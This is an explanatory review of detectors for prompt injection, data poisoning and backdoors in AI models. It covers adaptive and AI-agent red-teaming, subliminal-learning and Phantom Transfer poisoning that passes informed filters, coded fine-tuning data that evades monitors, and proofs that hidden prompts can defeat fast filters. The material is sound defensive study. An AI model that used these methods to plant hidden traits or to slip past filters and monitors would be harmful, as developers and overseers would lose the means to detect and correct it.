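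The study is very small, however. Two of the six settings did not have a working attack to begin with. Only two attacks still worked after the disguise, and with no escapes in two trials, the 95% upper limit on the escape rate is

1 − 0.05^(1/2) ≈ 78%.

One of the two attacks exceeded the threshold by only four answers out of 90. All twelve models came from one model family, and the planted content was always a name, which can be worded in fewer ways than a general opinion. Sun and colleagues write that the lack of escapes does not show that the scanner resists this attacker.

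The scanner did worse in an earlier experiment by the same team, although the attacker knew less about it, only that repetition made detection easier. The team trained three models. The attack still worked in two of them, and the scanner missed one of those two. Across both experiments, one working attack in four got past the scanner.

The attacker in the larger experiment also could not learn from failure, because the researchers fixed both versions of the attack in advance and did not revise them after seeing the results. They also designed the attack before settling the scanner's final rules. A real attacker could test an attack against the scanner and revise it many times, since one audit takes only about 0.2 hours on a high-end graphics chip once the original model's outputs are stored.

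Some ways of evading the scanner may have no drawback for the attacker. The scanner can check only the tasks on its list. When the researchers removed the poisoned task, it classified 100 of 108 poisoned models as clean, although the attacks were as strong as before. It also missed two of three successful attacks that planted the word "Birds" in poems, because the original model already used that word.

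Changing the type of attack has a similar effect. Sun and colleagues tested an earlier scanner that, like Microsoft's, tries to reconstruct a trigger from memorised training text. It flagged two of the four models that had a trigger and none of the 18 that were poisoned without one. A certifier should therefore let the red team choose any kind of attack the vendor says its detector can find, since a team limited to disguising one attack may miss the easiest way past the detector.

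### Is an unlimited budget realistic?

A vendor could object that no customer faces an attacker with full knowledge of the detector and unlimited computing power and attempts. Locks and safes are useful even though a determined expert can open them. If every detector fails the hardest possible test, the test can't help a buyer choose between them.

Nasr and colleagues reply that they set out to test whether a defence works at all, not to measure how hard it is to break. Security researchers usually assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample resources, so that the result reflects the defence itself. Under that assumption, a defence can still rely on the attacker's limited computing power. Good encryption does, because breaking it would take more computation than anyone can perform. A defence that a cluster of graphics chips can break in a day offers no comparable protection.

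These tests allowed a modest maximum of 800 queries, and the median first success against each of the four detectors came after 21 to 46 queries. Liu and colleagues put the cost of training DataSentinel's model at $0.90, so an attacker with the public code could train a copy to practice on for about that price. An attacker who finds a text that works can also reuse it against every customer who runs the same detector.

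The objection is stronger when it concerns feedback. The automated search had access to each detector's confidence score, which someone leaving a comment on a website would not have. The same attacker might need far longer if the vendor kept the detector private, limited queries and watched for repeated attempts. But contestants in the public contest succeeded without seeing scores or knowing that a detector was present. Restricting feedback would be unrealistic when testing a detector that anyone can download, since an attacker can run it on their own computer as often as necessary.

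Instead of choosing a single limit on queries, a tester could plot attack success against the number of queries, with a separate curve for each level of access. A buyer could then find the point that matches the likely attacker. Other industries do something similar by scoring attacks for the time, skill and equipment they require.

### AI agents as attackers

Adaptive testing used to need scarce experts, which is one reason developers avoided it. In 2026, several teams used AI agents to do it. *Claudini* (2026) gave coding agents a library of more than 30 published attack methods and let them write and test improved ones in a loop. One target was GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The agents' best method got 80% of 40 new harmful requests labelled as safe, compared with 47.5% for the best existing method.

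Of the new studies, this one comes closest to testing a stand-alone detector, although the target was a filter for harmful requests and the attacker had its weights. The researchers measured only whether the filter gave the wrong label. Some of the altered requests might not have drawn a harmful answer from the model behind the filter, so the 80% figure does not meet the rule that an attack must both get past the detector and succeed. The agents mostly recombined known techniques, and did much worse without the library. The researchers argue that such automated attacks should be the minimum standard for testing any defence.

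*Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes an AI system that investigates why commercial agents fail and turns its findings into reusable attack ideas. With one attempt per new case, attacks based on these ideas succeeded 47.0% of the time on average, compared with 32.8% for the best automated search. Neither study compared its agents with people.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI compared an automated attacker with human red-teamers. They trained the attacker, a model based on GPT-5.5 called GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models that were learning at the same time. They then tested it on scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios and human red-teamers in 13%.

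OpenAI's 13% is not comparable with the 100% in Nasr and colleagues' contest. The contest counted a scenario as broken if any of hundreds of people broke it, while the 13% seems to be an average over attacks that people had written. Access to the target also explains part of GPT-Red's lead. An ordinary GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack without querying the target did about as well as the human average, and did much better once it could query. Wallace and colleagues add that people may come up with scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

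Even with these reservations, the gap between human and automated attackers has narrowed considerably since October 2025, and in this one contest the AI attacker did better than the average human entry. Nobody has yet shown that an AI attacker can match a large crowd of people working on the same detector. There is no comparable contest between people and AI agents for detectors of poisoned training data.

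AI attackers would make adaptive tests cheaper to repeat, but a certifier could not treat ten runs of the same attacker as ten independent campaigns, because the runs would probably miss the same weaknesses. Vendors could also train against the attacker. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and GPT-Red's success rate against that model in the contest scenarios fell below 4%. Much of that improvement may be real, since GPT-5.6 also resisted the human-written attacks from the contest. But a certifier who tested GPT-5.6 only with GPT-Red would be using an attacker the model had been trained against, so at least part of the red team has to be new to the vendor.

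## Can poisoned data pass a filter that has been told about the attack?

An adaptive test gives the attacker detailed knowledge of the detector. In 2026, researchers did the reverse with training data. They gave the filters information about the attack, and most of the poison still got through. Their attack was based on an odd property of language models called subliminal learning.

### Traits that spread through unrelated text

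In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text written by another model, even though the text never mentions that trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported the effect in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the best-known case. A model instructed to love owls wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed any output that referred to the trait. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the numbers. It chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than the original model. Broadly harmful behaviour spread in the same way.

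Tests that judge samples one by one have a problem when each poisoned sample is only a list of numbers, because a neutral model could have written exactly the same list. The tester's label "poisoned" then records where the sample came from, and the sample itself may contain nothing for a detector to find.

Gisler and colleagues found the effect in ordinary prose too. Their models paraphrased 1,000 sentences, and a language-model judge discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Fine-tuning on a dolphin-loving model's paraphrases raised the preference for dolphins by 19.1 points compared with fine-tuning on a neutral model's. The rise was still 18.1 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. But the effect was strong for only two of the five animals, and for owls it was not statistically significant.

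Subliminal learning is also fragile. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that, in small open models, the effect appeared only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small adapter, and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. After training, one model named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training and in 12.9% with no system prompt, compared with 8.9% before training. The clearest results come from pairs of models with the same origin, so an attacker would have to guess which model the victim will train.

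### Filters that knew what to look for

*Phantom Transfer*, published in February 2026 and revised in October, describes an attack that uses everyday instructions with short, harmless-looking answers. Training on this data makes a model favour one of four targets: Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Joseph Stalin or the United Kingdom. The attack worked on models from three families, including when a model from a different family had written the data.

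To measure success, the researchers asked each trained model roughly 50 questions, such as which president it liked best, and counted the answers that named the target. The average was 51% over 32 training runs, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data in the same style.

The researchers tried eleven defences, apparently including a control that deletes 10% of the samples at random. Two of the filters had both an ordinary and an informed version. One removes samples with unusually frequent words, and its informed version could compare the suspect data with a clean set that differed only in the poison. The other is a language-model judge, whose informed version was given the target's name, an explanation of how the attack worked and a list of direct and indirect signs to look for.

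A filter's failure to catch one poison means little unless it can catch others, so the researchers also ran the filters on older poisons. The table shows the share of samples flagged.

| Data | Version of the filter | Word frequency | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger word | Ordinary | 100% | 100% |
| Data that gives a model Hitler's persona | Informed | 100% | 100% |
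| Poison hidden in text about Israeli dishes | Informed | 0% | 100% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Ordinary | 4.1–5.1% | 0.1–1.2% |
| Phantom Transfer, four targets | Informed | 4.3–5.4% | 1.4–5.8% |
| Clean data in the same style | Ordinary | 3.6% | 7.8% |

No filter in the table flagged more than 6% of the new poison, which is about the rate of false alarms on clean data. The ordinary judge even flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones. A filter like that can make matters worse. If a share π of the data is poisoned, the share after filtering is

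π · (1 − TPR) / [ π · (1 − TPR) + (1 − π) · (1 − FPR) ].

If half the data were poisoned, a filter with a true-positive rate of 1.2% and a false-positive rate of 7.8% would raise the poisoned share to 51.7%.

### Attack success after filtering

The researchers then trained four models on the filtered data. Averaged over all models and targets, the attack success rate was 55.7% after random deletion and 47.7% after filtering by the informed judge. It was lowest, at 35.9%, when another model paraphrased every sample.

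*Phantom Transfer* calls these reductions marginal. That description fits the judge, but paraphrasing cut the average success rate by more than a third. In GPT-4.1 Mini, it cut the Reagan attack's success rate from 78% to 24%. The individual figures are rough because each comes from one training run and about 50 questions, so a score near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points. The averages are more reliable, and even with paraphrasing, the average was more than 100 times the rate for clean data.

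Activation clustering, spectral signatures and two related methods made little consistent difference. The test most favourable to the defender used a classifier trained on real poison for the same four targets, which a defender would not normally have. The classifier sorted samples into five classes, one for clean data and one for each target, and was right 40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

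After this classifier had filtered the data, the Stalin attack on GPT-4.1 Mini failed completely, but the other three attacks still succeeded 34% to 56% of the time. The classifier let through 9,346 of the Stalin samples and only 4,266 of the UK samples, yet filtering did not weaken the UK attack. A tester who only counted flagged samples would have ranked these two results in the wrong order.

The classifier also recognised the Stalin samples more easily than the others, perhaps because their vocabulary was more distinctive. For the other targets, nobody knows what the model is picking up. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), who developed the attack, write in their blog post *phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* that they cannot point to the poison in the data even when they know the target.

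### How much the result proves

The main datasets were entirely poisoned, unlike a web crawl with a few planted pages. According to the blog post, success also depended on the poisoned share of the data. Training on 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as training on 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean ones. In the 250-document study, success depended instead on the absolute number of poisoned documents. One commenter on the post suggests that the results differ because the gibberish backdoor needed a rare trigger that never appears in clean text, so clean text did not weaken it. A general fondness for Reagan affects ordinary answers, so in this account every clean sample pulls the model back towards normal.

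The attack is most realistic in fine-tuning, where a developer may buy a whole dataset from one supplier or generate it with one model. Even there, it suits only products that need short answers. Training on the poisoned data cut GPT-4.1's average answer from 273 characters to 33, and clean data in the same style did the same. The attack's strength was also hard to predict. In a wider test with 30 public figures, many of the attacks had some effect, but the size of the effect varied widely from person to person.

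The researchers ran no formal test with human reviewers, though they read samples themselves and thought them harmless. Their judge was GPT-5.1-mini, a small model, and a stronger one might detect more. These results do not prove that no filter could work, which would require a mathematical argument.

### Signals that no single sample contains

A year before Phantom Transfer, Davies, Winsor and colleagues (2025) argued in *Fundamental Limitations in Defending LLM Finetuning APIs* that checking items one at a time has a built-in weakness. They studied a different attacker, a customer who pays to fine-tune a company's model and wants it to answer forbidden questions. The company screens the customer's training data and may also monitor the finished model's output.

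A model can word the same harmless reply in several natural ways. A shop assistant might say "certainly" when the till is full and "of course" when it is empty. Each reply is normal, and only someone who compared many replies with the state of the till could discover the code. A model can learn such a code from training samples that are all harmless requests with harmless replies. If every reply is one that the unpoisoned model often gives, a filter can't flag it without flagging the same reply in innocent data. Any filter's true-positive rate then equals its false-positive rate.

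Davies and colleagues based two attacks on this principle, and OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted the data. Without further monitoring, the models answered at least 98% of the forbidden multiple-choice questions correctly. They then added two monitors based on o1-mini, one looking for policy violations and one for anything suspicious. The attackers still got between 82% and 100% of the answers. Accuracy for two older attacks that used visible ciphers fell to between 16% and 34%.

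A defender who knows the code is in a much better position. *Phantom Transfer* rebuilt both attacks with harmless questions and gave a GPT-5 judge the full codebook. The judge flagged all 1,035 coded samples in each attack and none of the 1,035 clean ones. The test was easy, though, because the clean samples asked for the answer letter outright, which made them look quite different from the coded ones. It did not include innocent requests of the same kind as the coded ones. An attacker could also choose another code.

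Checking many samples together should detect poisoning more reliably than checking them one at a time. The ordinary word-frequency filter flagged 5.1% of the UK poison and 3.6% of clean data, rates too close to show whether any one sample is poisoned. In a set of 10,000 samples, it would flag about 510 if all were poisoned and 360 if all were clean. If the samples were independent, the clean count would normally vary by only about 19 either way, so a difference of 150 would be easy to detect.

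It is hard to know how many samples the filter should flag in a clean dataset. The same filter flagged none of the clean samples in the rare-word test, so its flagging rate varies more between clean datasets than between clean and poisoned ones. Davies and colleagues also found that their code still worked when they spread it over nine times as many wordings, which makes patterns harder to see. They consider it impractical to compare subsets of any useful size in pre-training data.

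### Tracing a behaviour back to its data

Another approach ignores what a sample says and estimates what it does to the model. Researchers call this training data attribution. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026), in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, tested it on number sequences that carried a preference for an animal, with three models and three animals for each. One of their methods approximates

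influence(*z*) = ∇L(*z*)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(*q*),

where *z* is a training sample, *q* is an answer that names the animal, L is the model's loss on each, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights and H describes how the loss curves around the current weights. A high score means that training on *z* should make the answer *q* more likely.

Scoring the samples sometimes worked very well. For one model and the target "dog", the highest-scoring 30% of samples alone produced the full effect. With "elephant", the same model and method separated the data much less clearly. In three of the nine combinations, models trained on the highest-scoring tenth of the samples did not differ reliably from models trained on the lowest-scoring tenth. Weckbecker and colleagues found no consistent explanation for these differences.

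Scores for single tokens were more reliable than scores for whole samples, probably because the signal is in a few tokens scattered over many samples. A developer can use token scores to keep a sample but exclude its suspicious tokens from training. Tests that count flagged samples don't measure how well a tool supports this. All these methods also require the answer *q*, so the developer has to know which behaviour to look for before searching.

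### Which claims about a filter survive

A vendor can still claim that a given version of a filter catches a named kind of poison in a named kind of data, and the judge's perfect score on the rare-word backdoor is evidence for such a claim. The vendor can also still make claims about false positives. But a high score on known poisons does not show that filtered data is safe to train on, since the judge that caught every control sample missed nearly all of the new poison.

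A tester can claim that filtering stops an attack if they retrain a model on the data that remains. The claim has to name the model as well as the attack, because the same attack can succeed at different rates on different models. After the informed judge filtered the data, the Stalin attack succeeded 55% of the time on GPT-4.1 Mini and 12% on OLMo-2.

When a vendor's tool misses a new attack, testers could give it a description of the attack and run it again. If the tool then catches the attack, an update may solve the problem. If it still fails, better instructions are unlikely to help, and the developer needs a different kind of check.

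### Audits of the trained model

One such check is an audit after training, in which a person or an AI system questions the finished model. *Phantom Transfer* reports several audits of its pro-Reagan models. Petri, an open-source tool in which an AI auditor probes another model, barely distinguished the poisoned models from a clean one. With its standard instructions, it gave poisoned Gemma-3 a "needs attention" score of 6.8 out of 10 and clean Gemma-3 6.4.

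Asking the model directly worked better. The auditors put four questions to each model, including what it was loyal to, and GPT-5 judged the answers. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models and in 30% of evaluations of the clean one. That false-alarm rate is too high for rejecting models automatically, and GPT-5 seldom identified the problem, mentioning Reagan in at most 40% of evaluations of any model. The only clean model was a Gemma-3, so for the other three models it is unclear how many alarms the poison caused.

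In a backdoored version, hints of Reagan make the model favour Catholicism. GPT-5 never identified this backdoor from answers to the same questions. It noticed something in 80% of evaluations of Gemma-3, but in 20% or fewer for the other three models, compared with 10% for the clean model.

The paper's results suggest another possible sign of poisoning that these audits did not use, a drop in benchmark scores. GPT-4.1 Mini scored between 23% and 36% on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, after training on poison written by Gemma-3, compared with 56% after training on clean data from the same source. A developer with a trusted dataset in the same style could look for such a drop, though it was much smaller when GPT-4.1 had written the data.

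Auditors do better when they can also see the training data and the model from before fine-tuning. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent this access and tools to run its own tests. They tried it on eight attacks that content filters had missed and five harmless fine-tunes, auditing each 20 times. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the agent detected 56.2% of the attacks, compared with 23.1% when it could only read the data. It could, for example, work out a cipher from the training samples and then use it to question the model.

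Subliminal learning had the lowest detection rate of the eight attacks. When the agent did detect it, the reason was often that it took the instruction to reply only with numbers for a jailbreak. The 1% false positive rate comes from 100 audits of only five harmless models, so it is weak evidence of the rate for other harmless models. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, and a current model would probably do better. Such an audit requires the training data and the model from before and after fine-tuning, which most deployers don't have.

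### Records of where the data came from

A sample's origin might reveal poison that its content doesn't. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model produced each piece of training data and testing that model directly for unwanted traits. Such testing would have been easy in their experiments, because the model that wrote the innocent paraphrases would have openly stated a love of dolphins. Provenance records also let a developer remove all of a supplier's data once a problem is found, without having to identify the bad samples.

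A supplier who plants poison can lie in the record about the model and its instructions. A developer can reduce the risk by limiting how much of a dataset comes from any one source, since Phantom Transfer depends on what share of the data is poisoned. Nobody has established a safe limit. Draganov and colleagues report that one mixture of half poisoned and half clean samples had no effect, but the backdoored version of the attack worked with half of its data clean.

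## What can be mathematically proved about a detector?

Failed attacks never rule out a more effective one, so some researchers try to prove limits that hold for every attack of a given size. A "certificate" in their papers is usually a number that a program computes for one model or one input, not a third party's statement. The certification body that Reese and colleagues recommend could accept such a certificate as evidence, but it would first have to check that the product meets the conditions of the proof.

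A formal guarantee depends on the attacker's limits, such as how many items they can plant, whereas statistical bounds from testing depend on which attacks the tester collected. Most formal guarantees concern the model that a developer trains after using the detector, rather than the share of bad items the detector catches.

### How much damage can get past a filter

*Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (Steinhardt, Koh and Liang, 2017) analyzes a developer who removes outliers and then trains a two-class linear classifier. The filter deletes items that lie too far from the average of their class. The attacker knows the filter and the clean data, and adds poisoned items numbering a fraction ε of the clean ones. Only poisoned items that pass the filter are used in training.

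For any classifier θ, they compute

bound(θ) = average loss of θ on the clean data + ε · (largest loss of θ on any item the filter accepts).

Training picks the classifier with the lowest total loss on the clean and poisoned data together. Its loss therefore can't exceed the bound computed at any choice of parameters θ, whatever data the attacker adds. An algorithm searches for the θ that gives the lowest bound. The same search also produces an attack, which shows how close a real attacker could come to that bound.

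With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, the bound on the error rate was 7% for telling handwritten 1s from 7s and 10% for telling dogs from fish. None of the attacks tested pushed the error above 4% on either task. Film reviews were much harder to protect. Adding 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% despite the filter. The reviews contain nearly 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether the reviewer liked the film, which gives an attacker far more room inside the accepted region.

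These filters had an unrealistic advantage because they used the true class averages. When the filter computed the averages from the poisoned data, an attack with 30% poison raised the error on the digits from 1% to 40%, because the poison shifted the averages and the accepted region with them. With 5% poison or less, the digits were still safe.

The bound is also approximate, because it assumes that the classifier does about as well on new data as on its training data and that the filter removes little important clean data. The proof does not cover deep neural networks, and *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* leaves open whether it extends to filters that remove items with high loss. Steinhardt and colleagues intend the bound for comparing filter designs, because calculating it requires clean data that a developer under attack wouldn't have.

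### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a way to protect a model without finding the poison. The developer splits the training data into parts, trains a separate classifier on each part and lets the classifiers vote. A hash function, a fixed rule that turns an item's content into a number, decides which part each item joins, so a planted item enters only one part and can't change where other items go. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single bad item gives the attacker full control of the vote cast by that part's classifier.

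Suppose 250 classifiers vote on a picture, and 160 choose "cat", 70 "dog" and 20 "horse". Each vote that the attacker moves from "cat" to "dog" narrows the gap by two, so the result tolerates

(160 − 70) / 2 = 45 changes.

After 45 changes the vote is tied at 115 each. If the tie-breaking rule favours "dog", the guarantee is 44.

A change here means inserting or deleting one item. Altering an existing item counts as two changes, because it deletes the old version from one part and may insert the new version into another. The same vote therefore tolerates 45 added items but only 22 altered ones.

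The proof also applies to training data that is already poisoned. If the data contains up to 45 planted items, removing them would not change the answer, so clean data would also have produced "cat". The developer doesn't need to know which items were planted. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers triggers, provided that the trigger would not fool classifiers trained on clean data. This is because the classifiers vote on a picture containing a trigger as they would on any other input.

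The table gives some of Levine and Feizi's results. The fourth column is the number of insertions or deletions at which half of the test images are still provably classified correctly.

| Images | Training items | Classifiers | Changes tolerated | Accuracy without attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 448 | 95.9% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 509 | 93.4% |
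| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 20 | 89.2% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 100 | 4 | 55.9% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 9 | 70.2% |
| Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 5 | 55.7% |

More classifiers allow a larger gap between the votes, but each one learns from less data. Digits are so easy to classify that the loss of data hardly matters. On CIFAR-10, where ordinary networks of the time exceeded 90% accuracy, the developer gives up about 20 percentage points of accuracy for protection against nine poisoned images in 50,000.

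Accuracy falls much less if the developer trusts the images and doubts only the labels, for example when contractors label images that the developer collected. Every classifier can then learn from all the images without their labels. With 1,000 classifiers, this version tolerated 392 changed labels on CIFAR-10 at 89% accuracy.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes at least *n* clean items to learn, a dataset of N items can withstand only a number of poisoned items proportional to N/*n*. If that is true, partition-and-vote training is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, so better engineering may not improve it much. Tasks that need a lot of data, such as learning to write, would be inherently hard to protect.

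### Voting on text

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extends the method to language models. A language model generates one token at a time, and a change to one token affects all the later ones. In the strictest version of this extension, the models therefore vote on each token before any of them generates the next.

They also distinguish two guarantees. Stability means the attacker can't change the answer at all, and validity means the attacker can't produce a particular harmful answer. Validity is easier to guarantee. In the earlier vote, 45 changes might turn "cat" into "dog", but an attacker who needs "horse" has to move 70 votes to reach even a tie at 90 votes each.

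Their largest experiment concerned agents that choose which software tool to call. They divided 50,000 fine-tuning examples into 500 parts, fine-tuned a billion-parameter model on each, and had the models vote on the tool. In the median test case, an attacker would need at least 249 changes, or 0.5% of the examples, to make the ensemble call a different valid tool. The highest possible guarantee with 500 voting models is about 250 changes.

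The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. The guarantee can be just as strong when the choice is wrong. The main results include no single model fine-tuned on all 50,000 examples, so they don't show how much the split reduced accuracy. On one graphics chip, an answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Adapting only the last three layers of each model made answers about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median guarantee to 163.

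The guarantees are far weaker for free text. Ghitu and Wicker trained ensembles of 20 models on preference data and measured how many tokens at the start of an answer an attacker provably could not alter. Basic voting protected about six tokens against one change to the data, and half a token or less against nine changes. Adding a run-off vote raised the protection against nine changes to about one token.

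Real attacks were much less successful than the proof allows. With 10% of the preference data poisoned by the method from PoisonBench, attack success reached 48.9% on single models but never exceeded 5.7% on the ensembles. The proof covers only far smaller amounts of poison, so this result was measured rather than proved.

The voting models also all start from the same pre-trained model. Poison in that model would reach all of them, so the guarantee covers only the data used after pre-training. To guarantee an answer against the 250 planted documents in Souly and colleagues' study, a developer would have to pre-train at least 500 language models, each on a five-hundredth of the corpus.

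*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) describes ordinary training on the full dataset and the attacker's options as one optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. Solving the problem either finds a successful attack within the limits or proves that none exists. But solving time can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, so the approach is hard to apply to anything as large as a language model.

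### Attackers who watch the training

Most of these proofs assume that the attacker has finished poisoning the data before training begins. Companies that keep updating a model on user feedback give an attacker the chance to watch the model and adjust. Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, allow for this. In their setting, each new training item has a fixed probability of being poisoned, and the attacker sees the current model before choosing the poison. They prove that for any function λ of the model's parameters θ,

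long-run average damage ≤ the largest possible value of [ damage(θ) + expected λ(next θ) − λ(θ) ],

where the largest value is over all models θ and all the poison the attacker may use. Over a long run, the rises and falls in λ cancel out and only the damage remains. The researchers then look for the λ that gives the lowest bound.

Bose and colleagues could do this for estimating an average and for linear classifiers. In image tests with 1% to 5% poisoned data, three kinds of attack stayed below the bound. ServiceNow, the software company where one of the researchers works, presents the method in *Certifying robustness against dynamic data poisoning* as a way to protect reward models, which score an assistant's answers during training. The reward model in the experiment was a linear formula applied to the output of BERT, an older language model. The researchers leave deep learning to future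 work.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) analyses two outlier filters whose rules come from clean data. It proves that under some conditions, no amount of poison can bring the model to the attacker's target. Under other conditions, the attacker can get as close to the target as desired, and the number of poisoned items needed grows only logarithmically with the precision required.

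### A guarantee for a backdoor scanner

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) proves a result about a detector itself, one that scans trained image classifiers for backdoors. The detector takes an image from each class, makes 1,024 noisy copies of each and records how the model classifies them. The score is the share of all these classifications that go to the most common class. A clean model with four classes should score near 25%, because it still assigns most copies to their original class. In a backdoored model, a small trigger can make the model assign any image to the target class, so random noise often has the same effect and raises the score.

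To set the threshold, the user trains up to 100 clean models on a small trusted dataset and flags the suspect model if it scores higher than nearly all of them. The scanner is guaranteed to detect a backdoor if

Δ < σ · [ Φ⁻¹(1 − *s*) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π) ],

where Δ is the largest change that the trigger makes to an image, σ is the amount of noise, *s* is the threshold, π is the lowest rate at which the trigger still works under noise, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 1 and *s* = 0.5, the guarantee covers triggers up to size 1.28 if they survive noise 90% of the time, but only up to 0.25 if they survive it 60% of the time.

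In tests with small random triggers, the guarantee covered 98% of 50 attacks on traffic-sign models. On a harder dataset, it covered 40%, although the scanner caught 72%. With a more familiar trigger, a small square patch, the guarantee covered only 15% to 65% of backdoors on three datasets, while the scanner caught 75% to 95%.

These figures come from a setting that ignores the highest 20% of the clean models' scores, which lowers the threshold. The paper also proves a limit on false positives, which for a large number of clean models approaches

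0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 24%

in this setting. On CIFAR-10 the scanner did flag 5 of 20 clean models. Without the adjustment the limit is 5%, but the guarantee then covers only 5% to 45% of the patch attacks.

A buyer can't check the inequality for a suspect model, because Δ and π describe a trigger that the buyer hasn't seen. If the scanner raises no alarm, the buyer can rule out small, noise-resistant triggers with a single target class. The proof doesn't cover backdoors with several triggers or targets. The scanner also fails to detect WaNet, an attack with subtle triggers that differ from image to image, although Xiang and colleagues found that adding noise to the inputs quickly weakened the attack. The method needs inputs that can change in tiny steps, such as pixels, so it doesn't work on words.

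Detecting a backdoor requires some assumption about the backdoor or the data. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural pattern without knowing what clean data looks like. For example, if every review of a shop that mentions Tuesday is favourable, nobody can tell from the reviews alone whether an attacker wrote them or the shop has its best staff on Tuesdays. Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the backdoor is the strongest pattern in the data, and prove that a detection method works under that assumption. Their proof doesn't cover an attacker who plants a weaker pattern.

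### A limit on prompt filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a negative result about filters that screen prompts before they reach a model. In the paper's setting, the user does not trust the model. The filter's developer may query the model while building the filter, but the filter has no access to the model's weights and must run much faster than the model.

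Their main theorem, stated informally, is that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there exist a model and a source of adversarial prompts that make the model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can distinguish these adversarial prompts from the innocent ones, and producing them takes about as little computation as producing the innocent ones.

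The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These are puzzles that anyone can make quickly but nobody can solve quickly, even with many computers. In a standard one, the solver must find the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*, where *n* is the product of two secret primes. Starting from *r*, the solver has to square and take the remainder *t* times, one after another. The maker knows the primes and can use them to shrink the exponent first. If *n* = 7 × 11 = 77, the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 6 × 10 = 60 steps. For *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the exponent 1,024 therefore shrinks to 4, and the answer is 2⁴ = 16. With very large primes and a very large *t*, this shortcut saves an enormous amount of work.

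The proof uses such a puzzle to hide a harmful request in the seemingly random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. The model has time to solve the puzzle and carry out the request, but to a fast filter the word choices look like ordinary variation. The filter's true-positive rate on these prompts can barely exceed its false-positive rate, as with the coded replies of Davies and colleagues.

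Ball and colleagues also prove stronger versions. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, even a filter with more computing power than the model can't find the prompts if the model and the attacker share a secret key. Another theorem covers filters that check a model's output, but its definition of harm depends on solving a puzzle.

The model in the main theorem is built to find and solve hidden puzzles, and Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived. But they argue that some weaknesses in cryptography looked equally artificial until somebody exploited them, citing the theft of over $60 million from Ethereum contracts in 2016. The closest realistic case is probably a model from a supplier who deliberately tampered with it. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) shows that such a supplier could also hide a backdoor from anyone who inspects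 the model.

The theorem establishes that undetectable prompts exist for some model, not how often a filter misses the attacks people actually use. It also doesn't rule out a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone with such a filter could use it in place of the untrusted model, and would still have to make sure the filter itself was safe. But a company might reasonably pay for a trusted model to check every prompt sent to another. The theorem also doesn't cover filters that read the model's internal activity.

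Ball and colleagues proved that, if time-lock puzzles exist, no fast external filter works for every possible model. Their conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe is broader than what they proved. Under the same assumption, a vendor's promise of guaranteed detection with any model is false.

### What a proof could add to a certificate

None of these proofs would support a useful promise today for a filter that screens web text or retrieved documents for a large language model. Partition-and-vote training could support one for a narrow task. A certificate might state that, for half of the requests in a named test, no combination of fewer than 249 insertions or deletions in the fine-tuning data can make the agent call a different valid tool. It would also have to name the pre-trained model that the buyer assumes is clean.

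The certifier would need to inspect the code, because a small departure from the proof can void the guarantee. Levine and Feizi found such a departure in software they had borrowed. The software scaled images using averages from the whole training set, so a planted image could have influenced every classifier. They changed it to scale each part of the training set using that part's own averages.

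A fixed filter that judges each item separately can safely run before the data is split into parts. A detector that compares items, such as activation clustering, would have to run within each part, since one planted item might otherwise change which clean items the detector removes from other parts.

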